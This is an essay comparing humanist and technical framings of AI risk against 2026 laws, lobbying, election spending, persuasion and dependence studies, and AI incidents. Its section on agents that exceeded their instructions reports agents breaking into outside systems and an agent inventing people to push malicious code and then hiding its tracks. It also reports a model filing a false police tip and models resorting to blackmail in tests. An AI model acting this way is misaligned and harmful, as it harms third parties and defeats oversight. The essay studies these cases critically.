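Opponents of personhood can answer the practical argument for it with practical objections. AI Frontiers concedes that a powerful system could use property and contracts to accumulate wealth at everyone else's expense, and that a company could copy one digital voter a million times. A safety researcher worried about loss of control might want a ban for these reasons, but the sponsors talk about God, marriage and lawsuits. The moral argument is harder to answer because a legislature can't settle by vote whether a machine feels anything.

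Still, the bans are ordinary statutes that a later legislature can repeal, so they are less final than their critics suggest. Rost, for example, writes that they close the question permanently. The bans mainly stop judges from deciding the question first, which seems reasonable for a question this large. The sponsors would give up little by adding an expiry date, and someone would then have to look at the evidence again.

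The bans may also fail to address the danger Harari described. AI Frontiers notes that the enacted laws leave open whether software could run a corporation, which is already a legal person. An AI system that controlled a company's accounts and contracts would have most of the powers the sponsors want to deny it, and only proposals such as Missouri's would prevent that. The bans also do little to help children. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a forum post that names child safety among the sponsors' motives, points out that blocking a lawsuit against an AI system won't stop a child from growing attached to ChatGPT.

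### Machine-made stories and other gaps

None of these laws addresses Harari's largest worry, that machines will write the stories that hold societies together. Article 50 comes closest, but its labels only show readers where a story came from. People can believe in a currency even when they know that officials invented it, and they might believe in a machine's story in the same way.

A law against such stories would need an identifiable victim and a date of harm, which are missing when a country's beliefs change gradually. Legislators would also have to define what was wrong with the stories. A false claim about a product or a polling station is fairly easy to define, which is why SB 1001 ended up covering sales and votes. The wrong is harder to define in a new religion, a popular novel or an unusually persuasive account of national history, which may not contain any provable lies.

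Free speech protections are a further obstacle in the United States. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive election deepfakes on First Amendment grounds, even though the law dealt with faked pictures of real candidates, a much narrower target than culture. China's government has fewer such limits, but it can regulate stories because it already decides which ones people may tell. Humanists who fear that someone will take control of a society's stories would be unlikely to see that as a solution.

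Europe's cultural quotas are a milder precedent. France makes radio stations play a minimum share of songs in French, and EU law requires streaming services to carry at least 30 percent European works. A government could similarly reserve part of a catalogue for work by people without banning machine-made work. Officials would then have to decide how much AI help a songwriter may use before the song stops counting as human work, and they would have to rely on songwriters to report that help truthfully.

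Vallor's concern about judgement is even harder to write into law, because no single chatbot answer does the damage and the user asked for all of them. Schools can make pupils practise without a machine, but few adults would accept a legal limit on asking for advice. The same reluctance explains why New York's twelve prohibitions cover only users under 18. A chatbot there may still flatter adults and claim to love them, provided it tells them every three hours that it isn't human.

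## Industry, national security and money as rival explanations

Generals, companies and product inspectors had their own reasons to want rules for AI, and those reasons may explain some of the laws credited to either framing. Military interest is the first rival explanation to consider for the US Congress, since most of the AI law it has passed comes from defence bills.

The Emerging Technology Observatory's two-part study, *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA*, covers 147 documents from laws that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025. AGORA is an archive of AI laws and policies kept by CSET, the Georgetown research centre. Each document is either a whole law or a section of a longer one that deals with AI. About three-quarters of the documents (111) come from National Defense Authorization Acts, the yearly bills that authorise military spending, and the other 36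 come from 19 assorted laws. One of the 111 orders a trial of AI for managing fuel and refuelling aircraft in the air.

Annotators tag each document by where people will use the AI, what the government does about it, which features make the system more or less risky (bias, for example), what harms could follow, and the incentives to comply. The study left out incentives because the documents rarely mentioned them. Most documents order studies, fund research, set up evaluations or bring people together. Very few place requirements on AI systems. About twice as many deal with risky features as with harms, and more deal with support and planning than with either. Narayanan and Subbu Rathinam (2025), who wrote the second part, suggest that Congress may care more about harnessing AI than about its downsides.

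The tags don't correspond to either the humanist or the technical framing. Security is the most common risky feature, followed by reliability and safety. But the Emerging Technology Observatory explains that "safety" covers both military systems that must operate without GPS and a review of defences against AI-assisted biological attacks, and only the review resembles anything Amodei told the Senate.

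Not every section of a defence bill has a military motive. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) point out in *The NDAA* that the defence bill is one of the few Congress must pass every year, so people with AI proposals try to attach them to it. The act for fiscal year 2026 created an AI Futures Steering Committee of senior Pentagon officials, whose remit includes artificial general intelligence. The idea for such a committee probably didn't come from military procurement officials.

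*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) used the same archive but included proposals as well as laws, for a total of 684 federal documents up to 20 January 2026. A language model scored each document on 24 risks, giving a risk a 1 if the document didn't mention it, a 2 if it mentioned it briefly, and a 3 if it set out specific measures, usually in a paragraph or more.

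| Risk | Documents that mention it | With specific measures |
|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses and attacks on AI systems | 332 | 73 |
| Competitive races | 251 | 41 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 37 |
| Loss of human agency | 64 | 16 |
| Polluted information, loss of a shared reality | 41 | 12 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 |
| Devaluation of human effort | 16 | 0 |

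Nearly half the documents mention security, and about 6 percent mention either the central technical worry or Harari's worry about a shared reality. The scores should be treated with some caution because the project compared the model with human reviewers on only six documents, but errors would have to be very large to close a gap between 332 documents and 38. The count also measures attention rather than effect, and a single clause about deceptive models could matter more than a hundred sections on network security. Still, these numbers are hard to reconcile with the claim that either framing has captured Washington.

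### Where the EU's high-risk list came from

In Europe, the best rival explanation is older law. Article 6 of the AI Act classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is part of a product, such as a lift or a medical device, that already needs an outside safety inspection. It also classifies most systems used in eight areas as high-risk: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, policing, migration, and courts and elections.

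The product half of the AI Act follows a procedure that the EU has used since the 1980s. A manufacturer shows that a toy meets the essential safety requirements, puts the CE mark on it, and can then sell it in every member state. Makers of high-risk AI must follow the same steps and use the same mark. The drafters had little choice about this, because the EU can legislate only where its treaties give it power, and they give it no general power to protect stories or prevent extinction. It based the Act mainly on its power to harmonise rules for the single market.

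The eight areas owe more to fundamental-rights law. In these areas, a decision can deprive someone of a job, a benefit or their liberty, and European law already protected equal treatment, privacy and fair trials. AI-ethics researchers, who had documented biased hiring and credit software, are much more likely to have influenced this part of the law than Bostrom or Harari.

Two of the duties for high-risk systems probably weren't borrowed from the humanist or technical framings, though they resemble them. Article 14 requires that a person be able to halt the system with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". This resembles the off-switch in AI safety research, but EU machinery law has required emergency stops since 1989. The same article warns against relying too much on a system's output, which was also Weizenbaum's complaint. But in 1978 France passed a law that barred judges from basing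 their assessment of someone's conduct on an automated profile. That law and Weizenbaum's book came out within two years of each other, so both may have come from 1970s worries about computers in government.

The exception is a clause the European Parliament added in June 2023 on systems meant to influence how people vote. That is a humanist subject, but the Parliament had already been worried for five years about the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had used the data of millions of Facebook users.

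### Donors and the people they paid

Open Philanthropy's donors gave money largely because they believed the technical argument, so their grants are a way for the technical framing to influence policy rather than a rival explanation. National security is a rival explanation, because the Pentagon would want secure AI systems even if nobody had ever written about superintelligence.

Open Philanthropy started CSET in 2019 with a grant of $55 million. Politico reported in October 2023 that the foundation's money, channelled through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Two months later, Politico reported that the RAND Corporation had helped to draft President Biden's executive order, after receiving more than $15 million from the foundation that year for work on AI and biological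 risks. The order is therefore one of the better cases for the test of route. RAND's involvement would also fit the order's much lower threshold for models trained on biological data.

Politico found that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and others were also helping to pay for AI fellows in Senate offices, through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Knowing who paid a fellow doesn't establish what the fellow wrote, and senators could ignore both groups of fellows.

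The Future of Life Institute's funding grew far beyond Musk's first $10 million. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave it another cryptocurrency, which the institute valued at about $665 million. No humanist critic had a comparable sum. In February 2026 the institute began an advertising campaign, Protect What's Human, with a budget of up to $8 million. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina as the campaign's first states. In March Florida's governor told state agencies to work with the institute on training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from companion apps. Money from the technical camp, given to an institute known for its warnings about extinction, was therefore helping to pay for work on chatbots and children.

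### Election money in 2026

Super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates, took up AI on a large scale in the November 2026 midterms. Leading the Future, which began in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single federal rulebook. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million between them. Public First, which Anthropic backs, wants stronger safeguards.

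Estimates of the total differ. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) gives $72.3 million by 6 November, with $27.9 million from pro-industry groups and $44.4 million from safety and populist groups. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites another tracker's figure of $79 million across 68 seats. A later count, Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, puts the Leading the Future network alone at $37.6 million, so pro-industry groups probably spent more than $27.9 million. Meta had separately put $45 million into a super PAC to fight state AI bills, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026).

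Much of the money was spent on the race of one candidate, Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act who ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in June. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that the two networks spent $21.3 million for or against him, out of $50.7 million in all the primaries. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. The networks spent more cautiously after that, and by late October only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

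Party explains nearly all of the election results for the groups campaigning on AI. Leading the Future lost all three of the competitive general-election races that Gage counts, including the South Carolina Senate race, where it spent $4.8 million. Public First did better, but mostly with Democrats. All four that Gage names won, including Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53 and will now sit in Congress, while four of the five Republicans lost. The populist groups, which set out to make AI money a political liability, advertise that all 11 of their targets lost. But they counted Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice, and nine of the ten people were Republicans in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats.

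Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, also thinks AI decided few votes outside local contests, but expects a strong federal law in 2027 because members of Congress will be less afraid of the industry's money. The forecast is plausible, but Hashim edits a publication that depends on a funder concerned with AI safety, and President Trump would still have to sign the law.

This spending can't explain the EU's AI Act or Biden's order, which both came before either network existed. It also came too late to affect nearly all the drafting of SB 53. It may have influenced the RAISE Act, since Hochul negotiated the weaker final version in the months after Leading the Future began, but the timing alone doesn't prove that it did.

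### The campaign to override state laws

Industry's influence is easier to see in the federal effort to override state AI laws. In 2025 the House passed a moratorium on them, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. That December President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also cut some broadband funds for states with "onerous" AI laws.

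The White House then published its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on 20 March, recommending that Congress set a "minimally burdensome national standard" and create no new federal body to regulate AI. Under the proposals, states could not regulate AI development or penalise developers when somebody else misuses their models. They could still enforce general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child protection, decide where data centres go, and control their own use of AI.

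These recommendations would treat the two framings very differently. The White House wanted to stop laws that regulate AI development, as SB 53 and the RAISE Act do. But it also asked Congress to require age checks and features that reduce self-harm among children, much as the companion chatbot laws do. It is less clear whether the chatbot laws themselves would survive, because a law written only for chatbots may not count as a general one. Leading the Future's donors would presumably have been happy with most of the recommendations, but they are unlikely to have proposed the clauses on children, which probably reflect the political risk of opposing bereaved parents.

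Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of the main federal actions of the past year was a statute, but pressure can work without one. Colorado passed a broad law on AI discrimination in 2024, the nearest American equivalent to the EU's high-risk rules. After xAI and the Justice Department sued, the state replaced it in May 2026 with a weaker law based on notices, before any court had ruled. So AI-ethics research lost more to this campaign than either framing did.

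National security concerns then began to push the other way. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that the administration's attitude changed in April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model, which had an unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks. Officials who had spent months dismissing such risks started to take them seriously. Safety researchers had predicted capabilities like these, but the demonstration persuaded officials when papers had not. The danger that alarmed officials was also that people would misuse an obedient model, which is a more familiar problem for a government than misalignment.

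The warnings did have some influence that September. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) relays a Semafor report that Senators Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune were negotiating a safety bill, largely because of Coxon's resignation. The sources were anonymous, but the resignation explains the timing much better than defence or industry money does.

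### Why companies ask for rules

On 9 September, the day after Coxon announced his resignation, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements. According to LaCasse, the company's plan also included support for state laws that strengthen what it called the safety ecosystem, common standards among the leading laboratories, and global standards "even if that means slowing the advancement of model capabilities". OpenAI also emailed congressional offices to urge them to act.

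On a charitable reading, OpenAI was sincere. Its own agents had broken into another company's systems in July, which gave it good reason to change its mind. A company that wants to be careful also has reason to prefer a law to a promise, because a law binds its competitors too.

OpenAI's record makes the other reading hard to dismiss. Time magazine later revealed that OpenAI had lobbied the EU in 2022 against treating general-purpose models as high-risk. In 2024 it opposed SB 1047. Its federal lobbying spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024. Its president was still one of the largest donors to the network that wanted light regulation. In September 2026 Hawley was planning an investigation of the July attack, so Congress might well have written a law without OpenAI's help.

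Anthropic is a harder case. By Gage's count, it has given $40 million to Public First's parent organisation, and Sledge notes that it barred the money from being spent on elections. Citation Needed's *Public First* records another $3.15 million from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and five employees, and mentions critics who think the company backs policies that would help its business. Rules with high fixed costs favour large firms, and a reputation for safety attracts customers. But SB 53 and similar laws mostly spare small developers, which weakens the idea that Anthropic wants to keep them out. Kaplan also volunteered how few of Anthropic's models reach the usual compute threshold, which a company that mainly wanted to burden its rivals would have kept quiet about. Still, SB 53 largely requires what Anthropic was already doing, so the company could support it without changing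 much.

A company's position on federal pre-emption of state AI laws is probably the best available test of its motives, because concern about catastrophe and concern about cost should lead to different positions. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would set federal rules for the most advanced models and stop states from adding new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan proposed a federal floor instead, which would let stricter state laws survive. A company worried mainly about catastrophe should be able to accept a floor, while one worried mainly about cost should want a ceiling like the bill's. A sincere company might also want a ceiling, though, if fifty sets of rules took its safety staff away from their work. Anthropic has said it supports a group that opposes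 "federal efforts to freeze state progress without adequate federal safeguards", according to WYSU (2026). That wording would let Anthropic accept a ceiling if it considered the federal safeguards adequate.

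## What each framing foresaw and missed

Whether the warnings are correct depends on what AI systems have done, in ordinary use and in tests, not on the motives of the donors and companies that support them. Most of the evidence is case reports. One case proves that something can happen, and Anthropic defends its case studies by arguing that a concrete example gives other researchers something to measure. But measuring how often something happens also requires counting the times it could have happened and didn't. Few people have done that for either warning.

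### Persuasion and campaign advertising

Harari's forecast that chatbots would be good at changing minds has held up fairly well in experiments. The large British study described earlier tested persuasion on political issues, while *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek, Lewis and colleagues, 2025) tested persuasion about candidates. Two months before the 2024 US election, about 2,300 Americans talked with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect of advertisements tested in earlier elections. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, the shifts were about 10 points.

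The participants knew they were talking to a machine, so the disclosure duty that Harari and Dennett wanted would not have protected them. Most voters are protected at present because they seldom have such conversations, as the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues suggests. If one voter in a hundred had one, and it changed the vote of one in twenty-five of those people, 0.04 percent of the vote would move, though nobody has a good count of how many voters have them.

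Humanist writers also paid little attention to the possibility of persuasive machines correcting false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with a chatbot that argued against it. Their belief fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. The technical framing is more useful here because it directs attention to what developers reward chatbots for doing. As Hackenburg's team found, chatbots rewarded for changing people's opinions became less accurate, and a developer can test for this loss of accuracy before releasing a model.

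AI-made advertising in the 2026 midterms is well documented, but its effect is unknown. Political groups spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements, according to Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (2026). That was more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024, which implies a 2024 total of about $60,000. Some campaigns used AI in place of stock footage. Others made deepfakes, including a monologue that a Texas Senate candidate never delivered. By 11 October, the Wesleyan Media Project had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, more than 70 percent of which did not disclose it, according to Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (October 2026).

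Dennett predicted something like the fake monologue, and a disclosure duty would have covered the unlabelled videos if anyone had enforced it. But people commissioned these advertisements and decided where to show them, whereas Harari and his co-authors had imagined elections that humans no longer run. Republican-affiliated groups paid for about 90 percent of the advertising, in an election that Republicans lost badly. That result fits poorly with the idea that AI has a master key to people's beliefs, although Republicans might have lost by more without the advertisements. The technical framing barely applies to these videos, because the software did what its users asked.

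### Emotional dependence

Harari's warning about intimacy is harder to test, since researchers can't ethically try to make people dependent. In the best experiment so far, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu, Danry and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to text or one of two voices, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversation, but did not randomise how much people used the chatbot. Those who used it more were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people.

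Participants chose how long to use the chatbot, so the study can't show that heavy use made them lonely. Lonely people may use it more. More surprisingly, participants randomly assigned to have personal conversations ended up slightly lonelier but tended to be less dependent on the chatbot than those assigned open-ended ones. Among heavy users, non-personal conversations were associated with greater dependence. If other studies confirm this, a rule aimed at chatbots that act like friends could miss some people at risk.

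In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users, so the estimate implies about 1.2 million people. OpenAI gave the same percentage for users whose messages contained explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Neither figure establishes that ChatGPT caused the attachment or the suicidal thoughts. About one American adult in twenty seriously considers suicide in a given year, and many of these users would have been in distress anyway. OpenAI also chose the definitions and did the counting itself.

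The lawsuits are case reports, and their claims are contested and unproven. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida had done so in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the complaints include allegations that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and either assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on industry-wide policies.

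Weizenbaum would have recognised most of these complaints. He would probably have prevented the harm by refusing to offer the product for such uses, and the companion chatbot laws now restrict those uses slightly for children. But he couldn't have explained why a modern chatbot agrees with a deluded user, since ELIZA was not trained on anyone's approval. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered people. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The click-maximising feed had the same flaw, with clicks in place of approval. Technical researchers had described that kind of mistake years earlier, and a test for flattery could have caught the problem before release, but most of them had been thinking about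 more dramatic consequences.

### Agents that exceeded their instructions

The technical warning was most clearly confirmed in the summer of 2026. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing seven models on a hacking challenge. It had left their internet access on and switched off some of the developers' safeguards to find out the most the models could do. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. The agent invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it publicly, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

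AISI counted its runs, so the incident is more than an anecdote. Anthropic had meanwhile searched its own records for cases in which its models broke into outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports four, all from tests in which the model had been wrongly connected to the internet. The two investigations produced extremely different fractions:

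| What investigators examined | Number | With unauthorised actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI runs with Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| AISI runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| AISI runs with five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| Anthropic's transcripts of many kinds | 481 million | 4 | 1 in 120 million |

None of these numbers measures how likely an agent is to misbehave at work. AISI's come from a single hard challenge, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it couldn't succeed within the rules. The runs weren't independent, because one agent left messages and accounts that later agents found and used. Anthropic's fraction is misleadingly small because only about 2 percent of the transcripts showed any sign of internet access, so in nearly all of them the model had no outside system to attack. Anthropic also relied on Claude to review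 the transcripts that its first scan had flagged.

Technical researchers had predicted this kind of failure quite closely. Nobody told the AISI agent to deceive people. AISI believes it did so as a by-product of trying to finish its task, much as Wiener's bottle factory ruins its owner by making bottles. Redwood Research studied the separate attack by OpenAI's agents that July and, according to Fortune (2026), found the same kind of misalignment, in which the agents sought a high score and had no longer-term scheme. These incidents therefore support the early steps of the technical argument, about badly chosen goals, much better than the later ones about seizing power. The AISI agent covered its tracks and offered to work with other agents, whereas Anthropic found that the models in its four incidents acted alone and never tried to hide the evidence.

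AISI later recreated the test in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) found that the model often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. These findings seriously weaken the reassurance that Thorstad took from a model's refusal when asked about a terrible plan. However, the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, so it is unclear how far it knew what it was doing. Järviniemi and colleagues judged its reasons for this belief invalid, which makes the belief a poor excuse for the attacks but doesn't show that the model was malicious.

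A law that required testing would not have prevented the incident, because it happened during a test. Restricted internet access and live monitoring probably would have, and AISI is now adding both. AISI (2026) has since written that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. The humanist framing helps explain how the attack worked. Open-source software depends on strangers trusting one another's contributions, and the agent tried to exploit that trust with counterfeit people. Dennett had expected human swindlers to make them. A suspicious human stopped the attack, but maintainers who expect more such attacks will have to be suspicious of honest newcomers too.

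Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes some less serious cases, in which models exploited a software flaw, got around limits on their access to data, and in one instance submitted a sensitive form. Some of the websites involved belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal and suspended live internet access for its internal tests.

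Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) recounts that Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The instructions ruled out logging in, buying things and entering personal data, but not filling in forms. On a page about an unsolved murder, the model wrote in a police tip form that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, though the page contained no description. The police system flagged the tip as spam.

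Technical researchers would see an incomplete list of prohibitions, the problem Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell modelled. A humanist would be more troubled by the invented witness. One false tip does little damage, but thousands would make the line useless to people who really saw something. The tip would have been harmless if the model had reliably identified itself as a machine, so the humanist remedy might have worked better here than any rule about dangerous capabilities. A compute threshold would probably not have singled out Haiku, since it is one of Anthropic's smaller models.

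OpenAI responded to its own incidents by pausing training. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reported that the company announced the pause hours after disclosing, on 25 September, that agents searching federal websites had gone beyond their instructions. One had taken freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere. OpenAI gave a different account in a November post, summarised in EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. It dated the pause from 20 September to 1 October and explained that a research model had exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. If the later account is correct, the pause began five days before the disclosure and was prompted by a different incident.

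The pause is some evidence for the technical camp's remedy and against its worst fears. OpenAI could still stop training when it wanted to, so nobody had lost control in the full sense. It had already paused for two weeks in the summer (Fortune, 2026). Its engineers have since built a system that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Nothing in Harari or Vallor would have helped them build it. The system is a great improvement on July, when the company took nearly two weeks to notice what its agents were doing.

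But the pause lasted 11 days, bound only one company, and ended when OpenAI was satisfied with its own safeguards. A humanist would ask why that decision belonged to OpenAI. California raised a version of that question in court on 16 November, when it sued the company for unfair competition and creating a public nuisance. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports the allegation that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents "over 80 times" during testing. Without the total number of tests, that count could reflect either carelessness or an enormous amount of testing. The legal grounds are much older than the AI safety laws, so the state didn't need a statute on loss of control to bring the case.

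### Stories in the training data

Humanist writing about AI danger may have unexpectedly contributed to the technical problem. Claude models resorted to blackmail in earlier tests, and Anthropic traced the behaviour to internet text that "portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. The company says newer models no longer do it.

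This explanation is close to Vallor's mirror. People wrote stories about murderous machines, and a machine trained on those stories behaved like the machines in them. Harari claims that stories govern what people do, and his claim would be strangely vindicated if they governed AI systems too. Technical writers also added to that text whenever they described how an AI might resist shutdown. Still, this is a company's explanation of its own product's behaviour, and it accounts poorly for the 2026 incidents, since few stories feature a machine that sends a vague murder tip because a web page had a form on it.

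### What each framing neglects

Humanist writers seldom say at what point an effect becomes harmful. Harari doesn't specify how far a chatbot may shift a voter's views before democracy is threatened, and Vallor gives no way to tell ordinary reliance on a machine from a loss of judgement. Without a threshold, a regulator can't write a test that a company could fail, which is partly why New York's ban on flattering children is so hard to interpret. The humanists also tend to discuss "AI" as a single thing, although AISI's results differed greatly between models. Reducing deception requires knowing what the developers of the less deceptive models did.

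Technical researchers, by contrast, tend to stop at what they can test. They can measure in an afternoon whether a model obeys an instruction, but it might take years to learn whether its user has stopped seeing friends. An AI companion that never lies, never resists shutdown and does exactly what its user wants would pass nearly all their tests, even though a lonely person could spend a decade with it. Questions of meaning are even harder to test. If a machine writes better songs than a songwriter, the songwriter may no longer see much point in writing, even though nothing has malfunctioned.

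The work on gradual disempowerment is the main exception, and it also deals with ownership. The incident reports mostly don't. They describe what the model did, why it might have done it and how the developer will contain the next incident. The maintainer, the Philadelphia police and the federal agencies had all become part of experiments they never agreed to join. The police called the two months it took to detect and report the false tip "unacceptable". That objection is about accountability, and better alignment would only reduce how often it arises.

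### Jobs and electricity bills

Voters in 2026 had other worries. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) records that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots, and utility bills that they blamed on data centres.

Both traditions discuss jobs, but rarely as their main concern. Wiener began with them in 1949, and Pope Leo's encyclical placed AI in the Church's teaching on labour. On the technical side, Kulveit and colleagues described humanity's loss of influence as starting with the loss of paid work. But Harari's best-known essays are about language, and the standard technical argument for catastrophe doesn't depend on anyone losing their job first.

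AI's measured effect on employment is still small. Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 American layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, while American employers usually lay off more than 1.5 million people a month. The count leaves out workers whom companies never hired, and it includes layoffs that firms blamed on AI because that sounded better than falling sales, so the true number could be higher or lower.

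Both framings treat AI as something that talks or pursues goals, and barely mention data centres, their costs, or the power lines and water they need. AI-ethics researchers came closer, since "Stochastic Parrots" discussed the environmental impact of training large models. A person whose electricity bill has gone up may support a pause on new data centres alongside people who fear extinction, but for a reason that neither framing's founding texts discuss. Voters' complaints about data-centre costs and jobs also conflict. Goldman estimates that construction work tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend, so a moratorium like the one Sanders proposed in March would put some of those jobs at risk.
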